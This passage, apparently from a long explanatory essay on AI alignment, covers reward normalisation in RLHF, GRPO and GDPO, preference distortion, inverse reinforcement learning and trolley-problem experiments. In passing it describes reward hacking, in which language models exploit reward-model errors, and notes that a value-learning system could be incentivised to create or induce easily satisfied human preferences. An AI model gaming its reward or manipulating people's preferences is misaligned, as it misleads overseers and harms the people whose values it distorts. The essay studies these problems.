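If r is 0.9, the system may leave the reference policy for any change in behaviour with ρ above about 0.44. If r is 0.4, ρ must exceed about 0.92, so the change has to follow the proxy almost exactly. A weaker proxy therefore keeps the system closer to the reference.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings, including traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. It earned higher worst-case rewards than ORPO, an earlier method that maximises a single proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and its true reward stayed competitive. The second result is more reassuring, because the first is partly expected from training directly for the worst case. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose r. They tried several values in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result, and the values they kept ranged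 from 0.3 to 0.9.

The correlation places no limit on the candidates in situations the reference policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad. In theory, the system should avoid such situations completely, even if they contain a pot of gold, but in practice it has to estimate how often each policy visits a situation, and a poorly trained estimator can miss the rare ones. Liu and colleagues exclude trajectories that enter unvisited situations from their worst-case figures and report separately how often they occur. The figures therefore provide little evidence about new terrain like the lava that Alice forgot.

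## Reference answers and group averages in language-model training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to a prompt, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The comparisons don't determine the zero of the scores, and they determine the unit only if developers assume something about how noisy people's judgements are. Most remedies involve measuring scores relative to a reference outcome, which may be one particular answer or the average over the answers the model already gives.

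### What pairwise comparisons leave open

Developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ for prompt x to be

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here r is the score. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Fitting adjusts r to minimise the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

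This formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If we add a constant C(x), which may differ for each prompt, to the score of every answer to prompt x, it cancels and the model fits the data equally well. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that the method can approximate a true reward only up to an additive constant. If a poem scores 3 and a recipe written for a different prompt scores 1, it therefore doesn't follow that the poem answers its prompt better than the recipe answers its own. Two reward models can also agree on every comparison between answers to the same prompt while one scores an answer 3 and the other scores it −40.

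The unit of reward depends on the assumed noise in people's judgements. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one in which people pick the better of two answers with probability σ(gap/s), where the gap is the difference in reward and s measures the noise. If people pick the better answer 73% of the time, the gap is 1 when s is 1, and 2 when s is 2. The Bradley–Terry model sets s to 1, so a gap of one unit means that people pick the better answer 73% of the time.

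This kind of unit measures how reliably people agree, which can differ greatly from how much they care. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, while only 60% spot a dangerous dose in a medical answer. The score gaps are about 4.6 and 0.4, so a system that adds the scores gives the spelling mistake about eleven times the weight of the dose. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), common practice learns only the scores and ignores variation in how hard the answers are to judge.

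### When the constant matters

In the training step, developers usually maximise the expected score minus γ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the original. If π₀ is the original model, the best new model gives each answer a probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/γ).

Adding C(x) multiplies the right-hand side by the same number for every answer to the prompt, so the probabilities don't change. Subtracting a reference answer's score therefore doesn't, on its own, change the optimum. The same holds if developers add several reward models together.

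The constant does matter if they take the lowest score across several reward models, for the same reason the zero point mattered for the worst-case planner. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change the comparisons that model predicts, but it can change which answer has the highest minimum score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, faced this problem when they combined reward models into ensembles to reduce reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. For each task and model size, they built 25 reward models by pretraining five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. But on two of the three tasks, when reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores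 to different answers more than half the time.

To make medians and minimums meaningful, they added a small penalty to the fitting procedure:

η · (r(preferred) + r(rejected))².

The fit to each comparison depends on the difference between the two scores and the penalty depends on their sum, so the penalty can fix the constant with little effect on the difference. It pulls the midpoint of each compared pair towards zero, so the reference is in effect the average answer in the training data for that prompt, and no particular answer has to be chosen.

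In one test, each reward model or ensemble picked the best of several sampled summaries, and a larger reward model judged the result. At the largest size, summaries picked by ensembles with separate pretraining beat the original language model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. The plain mean was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine scores, while the minimum was worse overall. This limits how much the penalty mattered in practice, since a mean doesn't need a common zero.

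No choice of zero could have prevented the remaining failures, because all members of an ensemble made the same mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to be helpful, about half its answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later attempts to make ensembles more reliable or reduce the computation they need. One averages the parameters of several reward models, which produces a single set of scores, so there are no separate zeros to align.

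### The chance of beating a reference answer

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, do measure from a reference answer. They call an answer good if a person would prefer it to the reference, and they want the new model to produce the original model's answers with the good ones made more likely:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/γ).

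Comparing this with the earlier formula for the optimum shows that the reward must be the logarithm of P(good). Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference)).

The constant C(x) cancels inside the brackets. The logarithm, unlike subtraction alone, changes what the language model learns. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With the raw scores and γ = 1, training multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about ten, though a reader would hardly notice the difference between them. With the new reward, the factor is 1.01.

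If there are several goals, Wang and colleagues add the new rewards together. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so an answer's total is the log probability that it is good on every goal, provided the judgements on different goals are independent. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but multiplying each answer's probabilities gives 0.81 for the first and about 0.45 for the second, so the new reward favours the balanced answer.

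The product resembles Nash bargaining, with the chance of beating the reference in place of the gain over a default. In both, doing well on a goal reduces the weight of further gains on it. An extra unit of raw score raises the new reward by about 1 − P(good), so if an answer beats the helpfulness reference 90% of the time and the harmlessness reference 50% of the time, a small gain in harmlessness counts five times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. A helpfulness reference that the answer beat only 50% of the time would remove this difference.

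The four-policy example shows how much depends on the reference, if we treat the policies as four answers to one prompt and u and v as their scores on two goals. The table gives the chance that each answer beats the reference under both u and v:

| Reference | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 11.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | A |
| B | 4.2% | 25% | 1.8% | 0.0% | B |
| C | 0.0% | 0.7% | 25% | 0.0% | C |
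| D | 50.0% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 25% | C |

The choices match those of the worst-case planner because the gaps in this example are large. With smaller gaps, a trade-off can beat the reference. For example, an answer that is one unit better on one goal and half a unit worse on the other has a 27.6% chance of winning on both.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. When they trained for harmlessness alone, the references were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores as the reference. When they combined the two goals, they found explicit weights hard to justify, so they adjusted the references instead. In the RLHF runs, a weighted sum of raw scores had worked best with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, so they set the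 helpfulness reference somewhat higher than the median they had used elsewhere.

For each goal alone, the new reward did better than the raw score at every distance from the original model. It also reduced two habits that exploit the reward model: formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference without the logarithm made no difference, as the formula for the optimum predicts, and using the logarithm without a reference made results worse. The combined reward also did better than the best weighted sums, but the test counted an answer as a success only if it beat the original model's median on both goals, which is very close to what the new reward measures. A developer willing to trade some harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness would need a different test.

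### The average of a group of answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its reference from the model's own answers. For each question, the model samples a group of answers with rewards R₁, …, R_G, and each answer gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The lower reference is an average, as in mean-max normalisation, but over the answers the model currently gives rather than all possible policies.

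Subtracting a baseline makes training updates less noisy without changing their direction on average. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward cannot make them all more likely. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof. A group-mean baseline includes the answer's own reward, which shrinks the expected update slightly, but by the same factor for every question.

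Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and let p be the model's chance of answering correctly. For a large group, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO multiplies the question's weight by 1/√(p(1 − p)). A small improvement on a question that the model gets right 99% of the time, or 1% of the time, counts about five times as much as the same improvement at 50%. With groups of eight, the factor is only about 1.4, because most groups for the very easy or very hard question contain identical rewards and produce no update.

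If the model could learn each question separately, these weights wouldn't affect the optimum, since multiplying a question's rewards by a positive number doesn't change which answer is best. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so improving on one can make it worse on another, and the weights affect which one gets worse. The weights also matter when there is a penalty for moving away from the original model, because dividing a question's rewards by 0.1 has the same effect as making the penalty on that question ten times weaker.

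GRPO is a narrow rule in the terms used for variance normalisation, because it recomputes the spread for every question. Liu, Chen and colleagues call the result a difficulty bias. They point out that reinforcement learning more commonly normalises advantages over a whole batch, so every question has the same divisor.

They also criticise GRPO for dividing each answer's contribution by its length. Each word of a wrong 1,000-word answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a word in a wrong 100-word answer. This favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are correct. The five open-source programs they examined for an older method, PPO, had the same fault.

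Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, keeps the group mean and removes both divisions. In a comparison on mathematics questions, it kept answers from growing without limit and made wrong answers much shorter, while the model's reasoning remained about as good. Since they removed both divisions together, we can learn little from the comparison about the harm done by dividing by the standard deviation alone.

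### Several rewards at once

Developers often train for several goals together, such as correct answers in a required format and within a length limit. The simplest approach is to add the rewards and apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that this can lose information, using the example of a group of two answers with two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, although the second answer then meets both goals instead of one. This happens because dividing by the spread of two totals removes the size of the gap between them.

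Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

Aᵢ = w₁·(R₁ᵢ − mean₁)/sd₁ + … + wₙ·(Rₙᵢ − meanₙ)/sdₙ.

The developer chooses the weights w. A final step rescales all the advantages in a batch together, which doesn't affect the balance between goals. An answer that wins on one goal and ties on the other now gets 0.71, and one that wins on both gets 1.41.

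Liu, Dong and colleagues also consider three answers that each earn a total reward of 1. The first two meet one goal and the third meets the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and the researchers suggest that GDPO would preserve the difference between them. With equal weights, however, GDPO also gives all three an advantage of zero, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

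GDPO normalises the variance of each reward within each group, so it also sets how much the goals count relative to each other. In the tool-use experiment, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. Adding them directly makes the whole range of correctness worth six times as much as correct format. In an invented group of four answers, three have the right format, two score 3 for correctness and two score −3. The standard deviations are 0.5 for format and about 3.46 for correctness. After normalisation, correct format is worth 1/0.5 = 2 and the whole range of correctness is worth 6/3.46 ≈ 1.73. With no change to the weights, format has gone from a sixth of the importance of correctness to slightly more than equal importance.

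This exchange rate also shifts during training. In a group of 16 answers, getting the format right is worth about 1.9 standard deviations if half of them get it right, and 4 standard deviations if 15 do. If all 16 do, the format reward has no effect. One very bad answer in the sample can also change the rate, as the hopeless policy D did under variance normalisation.

The experiments compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. In tool use, averaged over five runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains for a model with 3 billion parameters were smaller. When Liu, Dong and colleagues still simply added the rewards but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the smaller model scored 0% on formatting. Without that division, a group whose answers differ only in format produces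 a much weaker update than one whose answers differ in correctness, which may explain the result.

The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These are the results on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems:

| Model | Accuracy at start | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit at start | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
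| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both accuracy and brevity, but all the trained models were less accurate than before training, because the nominally equal weights had favoured brevity over accuracy. Across the three models and five sets of problems, GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons, but it was more accurate in only ten, with GRPO more accurate in four and one tie. The claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO therefore overstates its advantage in accuracy. In programming with three rewards, the two methods solved about the same number of problems, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

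The comparison also changes two things at once. GDPO gives a finer training signal, but it also changes the relative weight of the goals, which a developer could have done under GRPO by multiplying one reward by a constant. A fair test of the finer signal would tune the weights separately for each method. The experiments tried different weights on length but did not tune them in this way, though GDPO had the better trade-off throughout. They also show that a stated weight can be a poor predictor of the result. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often the 7B model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of a quarter made a clear difference.

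Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this change, GDPO raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME to 57.7%, higher than before training, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. With GRPO and the same change, accuracy was 53.3% and 29.2% of answers were too long. The new reward defines the goal so that correctness comes before length, as the developer intended, so less depends on the exchange rate between the two rewards.

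Other developers have begun to use the method. *APE* (2026) applies it to a system that improves prompts for image generation, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent. Both adopt it because GRPO can erase differences between combinations of rewards, which is the reason the original paper gives.

### What comparisons reveal about average utility

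In practice, developers pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward model to them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well the result serves those people on average. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that the user prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger β means less noise. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

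If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many users take part. This is about 1.1 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. The reason is that strong preferences are under-represented in the data. With β = 5, a user whose utilities differ by 0.1 picks the better answer 62% of the time, and one whose utilities differ by 1 picks it 99% of the time. The second preference is ten times as strong, but it moves the probability only four times as far from 50%.

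We can turn their proof into a numerical example. Suppose about 20% of users value answer a at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The two groups' choices cancel out exactly, so each answer wins half its comparisons against any other. Answer a has an average utility of 0.2 and every other answer has 0.08, but nothing in the data distinguishes a from the rest. With many possible answers, a method can only guess, and it will usually miss the one that is about 2.5 times as good.

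RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Its distortion is at least roughly β when β is large, even if nothing restricts how far the model moves from the original. If the model must stay close to the original, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion in this analysis.

The exponential case arises because an answer that people see very often becomes an accidental reference outcome. The following numbers adapt an example by Gölz and colleagues, with β = 5:

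| Answer | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average | Wins against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

If almost all comparisons involve c, the scores of a and b mostly reflect how each does against c, and b gets the higher score. This would be harmless if the model could give c. But if the original model almost never gives c and training must keep it close to the original, the real choice is between a and b, and RLHF picks b even though a's average utility is more than six times b's.

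Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem. It looks for a policy, or mixture of answers, that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Because it compares policies directly, it doesn't need a score for each answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable limit, whichever pairs people compare.

The definition of distortion has its own reference outcomes. It gives everyone the same β, so a person who hesitates over a choice counts as caring little about it, even if she hesitates because the choice is hard. Distortion is also a ratio of utilities, so it depends on the zero point. If every answer in the first case were worth 0.5 more to everyone, no comparison would change, but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.2.

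Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the result to systems that know something about their users and can answer them differently. Given a list of groups, which may overlap, their method achieves the same limit for every group at once, still with one comparison per user. The limit cannot be improved if group membership is unrelated to preferences. But if the members of a group share a favourite answer and the system is allowed to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

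Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. For the group that did worst, average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Nash learning did worse than choosing a coffee at random, which gave 1.12, because it raised average utility for the whole population at the expense of several groups. In a second test, a language model playing different characters rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and the figures were 1.07 with their method and 1.36 with Nash learning. They describe both studies as exploratory. They had seen the coffee data before choosing its groups, and the second study used no human ratings.

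## What answers about distant hypothetical situations reveal

People can taste four coffees before rating them, but nobody can live through the best and worst policies a powerful AI system could follow. Min-max normalisation needs a value for both. Mean-max and variance normalisation need values for every policy, including many that nobody has tried. Random-dictator normalisation needs a value for each candidate's favourite policy, which may be just as far from anyone's experience. These values have to come from people's judgements about hypothetical situations, or from a model that extends their judgements about ordinary ones.

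An error in the value assigned to a remote outcome can change an ordinary decision. In the four-policy example, a system that uses min-max normalisation switched from B to C when an outsider threatened to cut the value of policy D under u from 4 to 0. The system would also switch if a user imagined D and valued it at 4 one day and 0 the next, even if her judgements about A, B and C stayed the same.

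### Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

Instead of asking questions, a designer might prefer to infer a person's values from her behaviour, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, and then extend those values to remote outcomes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's reward function, even if the system knows what she would do in every situation.

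They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour π. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases, so

p(R) = π.

The system knows π and has to work out both p and R. But some planner connects any reward function to any behaviour. One such planner simply produces π whatever R is. Here are three explanations of why the commuter from the first section takes the train every morning:

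| Planner | Reward for the train | Reward for the bus or walking |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Takes the train whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, so watching her for longer won't rule any of them out. This ambiguity is much worse than the missing unit and zero, because the first two explanations rank policies in opposite orders.

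Scientists usually deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward function, and argue that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a short program, so no pair that produces π can be much simpler than π itself. The explanations in the table are about as simple as that limit allows, because a short program can build each of them from π. A sensible account of the commuter is likely to be longer, since it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner pursue it backwards also turns any sensible account into another of about the same length, in which she wants the exact opposite.

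This part of the argument is only semi-formal, as they acknowledge, because a program's length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the correct account of a person is a single character. Nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language, but it would be odd to rely on one designed with the answer already in it.

An agent that doesn't know the true reward function could incur large regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem which shows that, for any policy, there is a reward function under which the agent's regret is at least half the maximum possible. Behaviour alone cannot rule out that reward function.

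The result also matters for normalisation. Suppose a system gives equal credence to u and −u because it can't tell them apart. Under a rule that passes the negation test, such as min-max, u and −u have the same normaliser, so they cancel and every policy scores zero. Under mean-max they don't cancel. With the values of u in the four-policy example, N(u) is 4.5 and N(−u) is 5.5, so u gets more weight and the system chooses A. It makes this choice without any evidence for u over −u, only because the average policy is closer to the top of u's range than to the bottom.

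Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions", which cannot be learned from observation. They note that people often judge one another irrational and often agree in those judgments, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise the same difficulty for systems that learn people's biases along with their preferences. Without some limit on what the biases can be, such a system can't rule out that people act to frustrate their own preferences.

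An answer to a question is also behaviour. If the commuter says that she would hate a world without trains, her remark is as consistent with a planner that makes her report the opposite of what she wants as with one that makes her report it honestly. Asking her about remote outcomes therefore helps only if the system assumes something about how her answers relate to her preferences.

### Preferences inside mental models

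Armstrong assumes that preferences exist inside people's mental models. What he calls a partial preference contrasts two situations along one dimension and keeps everything else the same, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor, or not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of muggers. Two people who behave identically can have different mental models, so the result about behaviour doesn't apply. Armstrong accepts that no fact about the world requires us to call these contrasts preferences, and that doing so is itself a normative assumption.

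He gives a formal version in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. A mental model contains variables, such as whether X is sleeping with Y and what their friend A believes about it. A judgement J compares two sets of situations in the model, S₁ and S₂, with

J(S₁, S₂) = −J(S₂, S₁).

The sign of J shows which situation the person prefers, and its size shows how strongly. For example, someone who values honesty may think it worse for A to be deceived about X and Y than for A to know the truth, with everything else the same. A normaliser depends on the size of J, which Armstrong admits is difficult to define.

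A commenter doubted that the equation holds for real people, who may prefer an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow. Armstrong regards this as a preference that depends on circumstances, which the model can include as another variable. The commenter agreed that this was an improvement but worried about what else the model might be missing. The commenter thought that nothing in the mind is a preference, and that the word describes a pattern in what people do. If so, looking inside the mind would not avoid the problem with behaviour.

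People have only a few of these models in mind at once. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about her taste in music, though she could answer a question about it immediately. Armstrong therefore includes the judgements she would make if something prompted her, such as a friend's question, an email or a television in the background. These judgements count even if she doesn't say them aloud. Each prompt must be short, and it must be the first she meets within some period, perhaps a week. No one could try all these prompts on a real person, so the system has to estimate the results.

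A one-step hypothetical uses such a prompt to raise an issue that is new to her. Armstrong's examples include the trolley problem and the question of whether Neanderthals should have human rights if somebody discovered a living tribe. He describes this as a first tentative step towards coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. A one-step hypothetical only reveals what a person thinks when she first meets a new problem, not what she would think if she were wiser.

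### When a question creates the preference

A reader asked Armstrong whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice that they then defend to stay consistent. Someone might answer the question about Neanderthals at random and find reasons for it afterwards. Armstrong replied that it was "a bit of both". He expects answers to unfamiliar questions to contradict each other more often than answers to ordinary ones, depending on the wording and the timing. But he doesn't expect them to be random, and he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative.

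Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking a man how much he would pay for a small violin. His answers to many hypothetical questions average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the questioner mentions, truthfully, that the violin is handmade. The evening has the fewest answers, so there is a case for giving each of them more weight. If he gave five answers of 5 in the morning, four of 5.5 at midday and one of 8 in the evening, the plain average would be 5.5, but counting each time of day equally would raise it to about 6.2.

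One might also decide that the man's real preferences are the ones he has in the morning, or that his liking for handmade things is a passing reaction to a pleasant word. Armstrong would settle this using the man's meta-preferences, his preferences about what his preferences should be. That is reasonable, but a system would have to elicit those with questions too.

Suppose a system uses the violin, an everyday good, as the common unit in the four-policy example. Between morning and evening, the violin's measured value rises from 5 to 8 under u but stays the same under v, so the ratio r rises by 60%. If r was 0.6 in the morning, it is 0.96 in the evening, and the system switches from A to C. Familiar outcomes are easier to judge than remote ones, but their measured values can still shift.

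Armstrong thinks that in practice a system could ask the man only one or two questions before his attitude to the violin changed and further answers became "tainted". It would do better to learn how he values things in general. For instance, if he has valued other objects more highly in the evening, the system can correct a single answer about the violin for the time of day.

Another of Armstrong's reasons for keeping the questions short is that a longer conversation lets the questioner create more extreme preferences. A system that will later maximise the utility function it is learning has an incentive to create preferences that are easy to satisfy.

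The commenter tailcalled asked whether the first answer might be the tainted one, since we usually expect people's opinions to become more valid when they think for longer. This argument is convincing when the first answer rests on an oversight. If the man forgot that he already owns a violin, his second answer is better evidence of what he wants. The argument is less convincing when he has no settled view and his final opinion depends on which question he is asked next.

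A system could partly separate the two cases by presenting the same considerations to people in different orders. If their final valuations are similar whatever the order, reflection has probably improved their answers, but if the valuations depend on the order, the questioning has created at least part of the preference. Each person can consider a question for the first time only once, so the test needs many people and can only show how people in general respond.

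### Three judgements about being poor

Even an answer that no questioner has influenced may be hard to interpret. Armstrong considers a person, X, who is not poor, and three judgements about what X would do in poverty:

- If X were poor, X would put spending before saving.
- X now thinks that, if poor, X would put saving before spending.
- X now thinks that, if poor, X would ask a personal accountant to recommend the best plan for poor people.

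Armstrong discounts the judgement about the accountant as factually wrong, because poor people don't usually have personal accountants. It may still be evidence of something more general, such as a wish to follow expert advice. Armstrong interprets some other mistaken desires this way. For example, he says that if someone wants to date a particular person only because he wrongly believes it would make him happy and respected, the system should treat happiness and respect as his preferences and steer him away from the relationship.

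X's belief about saving is also wrong as a forecast, but it is evidence of X's present values. X may think that a poor person ought to save, and may want to be someone who would. But if the system acts on this view after X becomes poor, it will hold X to a preference X no longer has. Armstrong describes this as a person railing against a past self's preferences while still bound by them.

X doesn't now have the preference for spending that the forecast describes, and may never have it, although this forecast looks most like a genuine preference because it describes what X would think after experiencing poverty. X's attitude to money could also depend on whether X became poor through medical bankruptcy, alcoholism or one bad investment, so there may be no single answer to what X would want. The system could influence which preference X ends up with. If it can more easily satisfy a poor person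 who wants only cheap comforts than one who wants to rebuild a business, it has an incentive to cause the kind of poverty that leads to the first preference.

Armstrong wants a process for combining preferences that gives an acceptable result whether it favours the forecast or X's present view. This requirement is hard to meet when the outcomes are remote. Suppose that under some candidate function X now rates the best policy at 100 and the worst at −100, but would get used to life under either and then rate them, on the same scale, at 40 and −20. The range is 200 by X's present judgements and 60 by the forecast ones. Under min-max normalisation, choosing the forecast would more than triple the candidate's weight.

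### Hypothetical and real choices in the laboratory

Psychologists have compared people's hypothetical answers with their behaviour in situations simple enough to stage. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave students ten hypothetical trolley-style dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. One to two weeks later, 192 of the students came to a laboratory, one at a time, and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one containing five mice and the other containing one. An experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine did not actually give any shocks. Another 83 students read a description of the scene and said what they would do.

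Of the students who only read the description, 34% said they would leave the five mice to receive the shock, while 16% of the students in the laboratory did so. Two other experiments also found people less reluctant to cause harm when the choice was real. According to Bostyn and colleagues, *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall et al., 2012) found that people were more willing to harm others for money when the situation was real than when it was hypothetical.

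The other experiment, by Gold and colleagues, used real donations to an orphanage in northern Uganda. Participants saw photographs and short biographies of some of the children, and could click a switch to take meals from one child instead of five. More of them acted than said they would in a standard trolley problem. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* points out that realism may not explain the gap, since the victims were children in the experiment and railway workers in the trolley problem.

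If people always overstated their reluctance by the same amount, a system could correct for it. It would also need to know whether people who say they would act are more likely to do so than people who say they wouldn't. The mouse experiment is less clear on this point. Bostyn and colleagues scored each student's approval of harming one to save several. A one-unit increase in this score multiplied the odds of redirecting the shock by 2.14 in the hypothetical version, which was statistically significant, and by 1.35 in the laboratory, which was not. They concluded that answers to hypothetical dilemmas don't predict real behaviour.

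Evans (2019) replied that there is too little evidence that the answers predict real and hypothetical choices differently, though average behaviour does differ. A rough calculation from the reported figures supports this criticism. It gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the laboratory result, which includes 2.14. If the two associations were equally strong, a difference this large would arise by chance about 36% of the time.

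Bostyn and colleagues also calculated that the data favoured no association over some association by 5.6 to 1. But for the alternative, they assumed a 50% chance that a one-unit increase would multiply or divide the odds of redirecting the shock by more than about 6.8. Because they tested against such strong effects, the comparison is weak evidence against a moderate effect.

The students also did not fully believe that the laboratory choice was real. On average they were 55% certain that no shock would follow, but only 12 were completely certain, and most felt very uncomfortable. Bostyn and colleagues got the same results when they left out the sceptics.

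The hypothetical answers did predict how students felt about the laboratory choice. Students who had approved more of harming one to save several reported less doubt and discomfort, and they pressed the button sooner if they pressed it at all. For value learning, this may matter more than whether the answers predict the choice. A student who hesitates for 20 seconds and then wishes she had pressed the button has acted against her own judgement, and her earlier answer may be better evidence of what she values than her choice.

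Later experiments used people instead of mice. In two studies reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants had to decide whether to let two volunteers receive painful electric shocks or to have a third person receive one instead. This time the shocks were real. Answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately" predicted what participants did. Bostyn's account for general readers, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest".

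After watching the volunteers receive the shocks, each participant faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. Bostyn reports that a participant's first decision did not predict the second. Both findings would hold if, for example, 79% of participants redirected the shock each time and their two decisions were unrelated, because 2 × 0.79 × 0.21 is about a third. If one real choice can't predict the next, it is unreasonable to dismiss hypothetical answers for predicting real choices poorly.

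The switching doesn't necessarily show that people are inconsistent, because many participants saw the repeated choice as a different one. Someone may think it better for each volunteer to suffer once than for the same person to suffer twice. A utility function can represent this preference if its outcomes include who has already received a shock, but not if it values each decision separately.

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested whether hypothetical answers predict choices made years later. He recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four or five years earlier. In the new task, each trolley threatened other participants' $1 bonuses, and a player could divert it towards a different number of bonuses. Players knew that one randomly selected decision would determine a group's payments. Players who had always minimised deaths in the earlier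 problems were more likely to minimise lost bonuses (one-tailed p = 0.003). Those who had earlier failed to act when acting would have saved lives were also more likely to let more bonuses be lost than necessary (p = 0.035).

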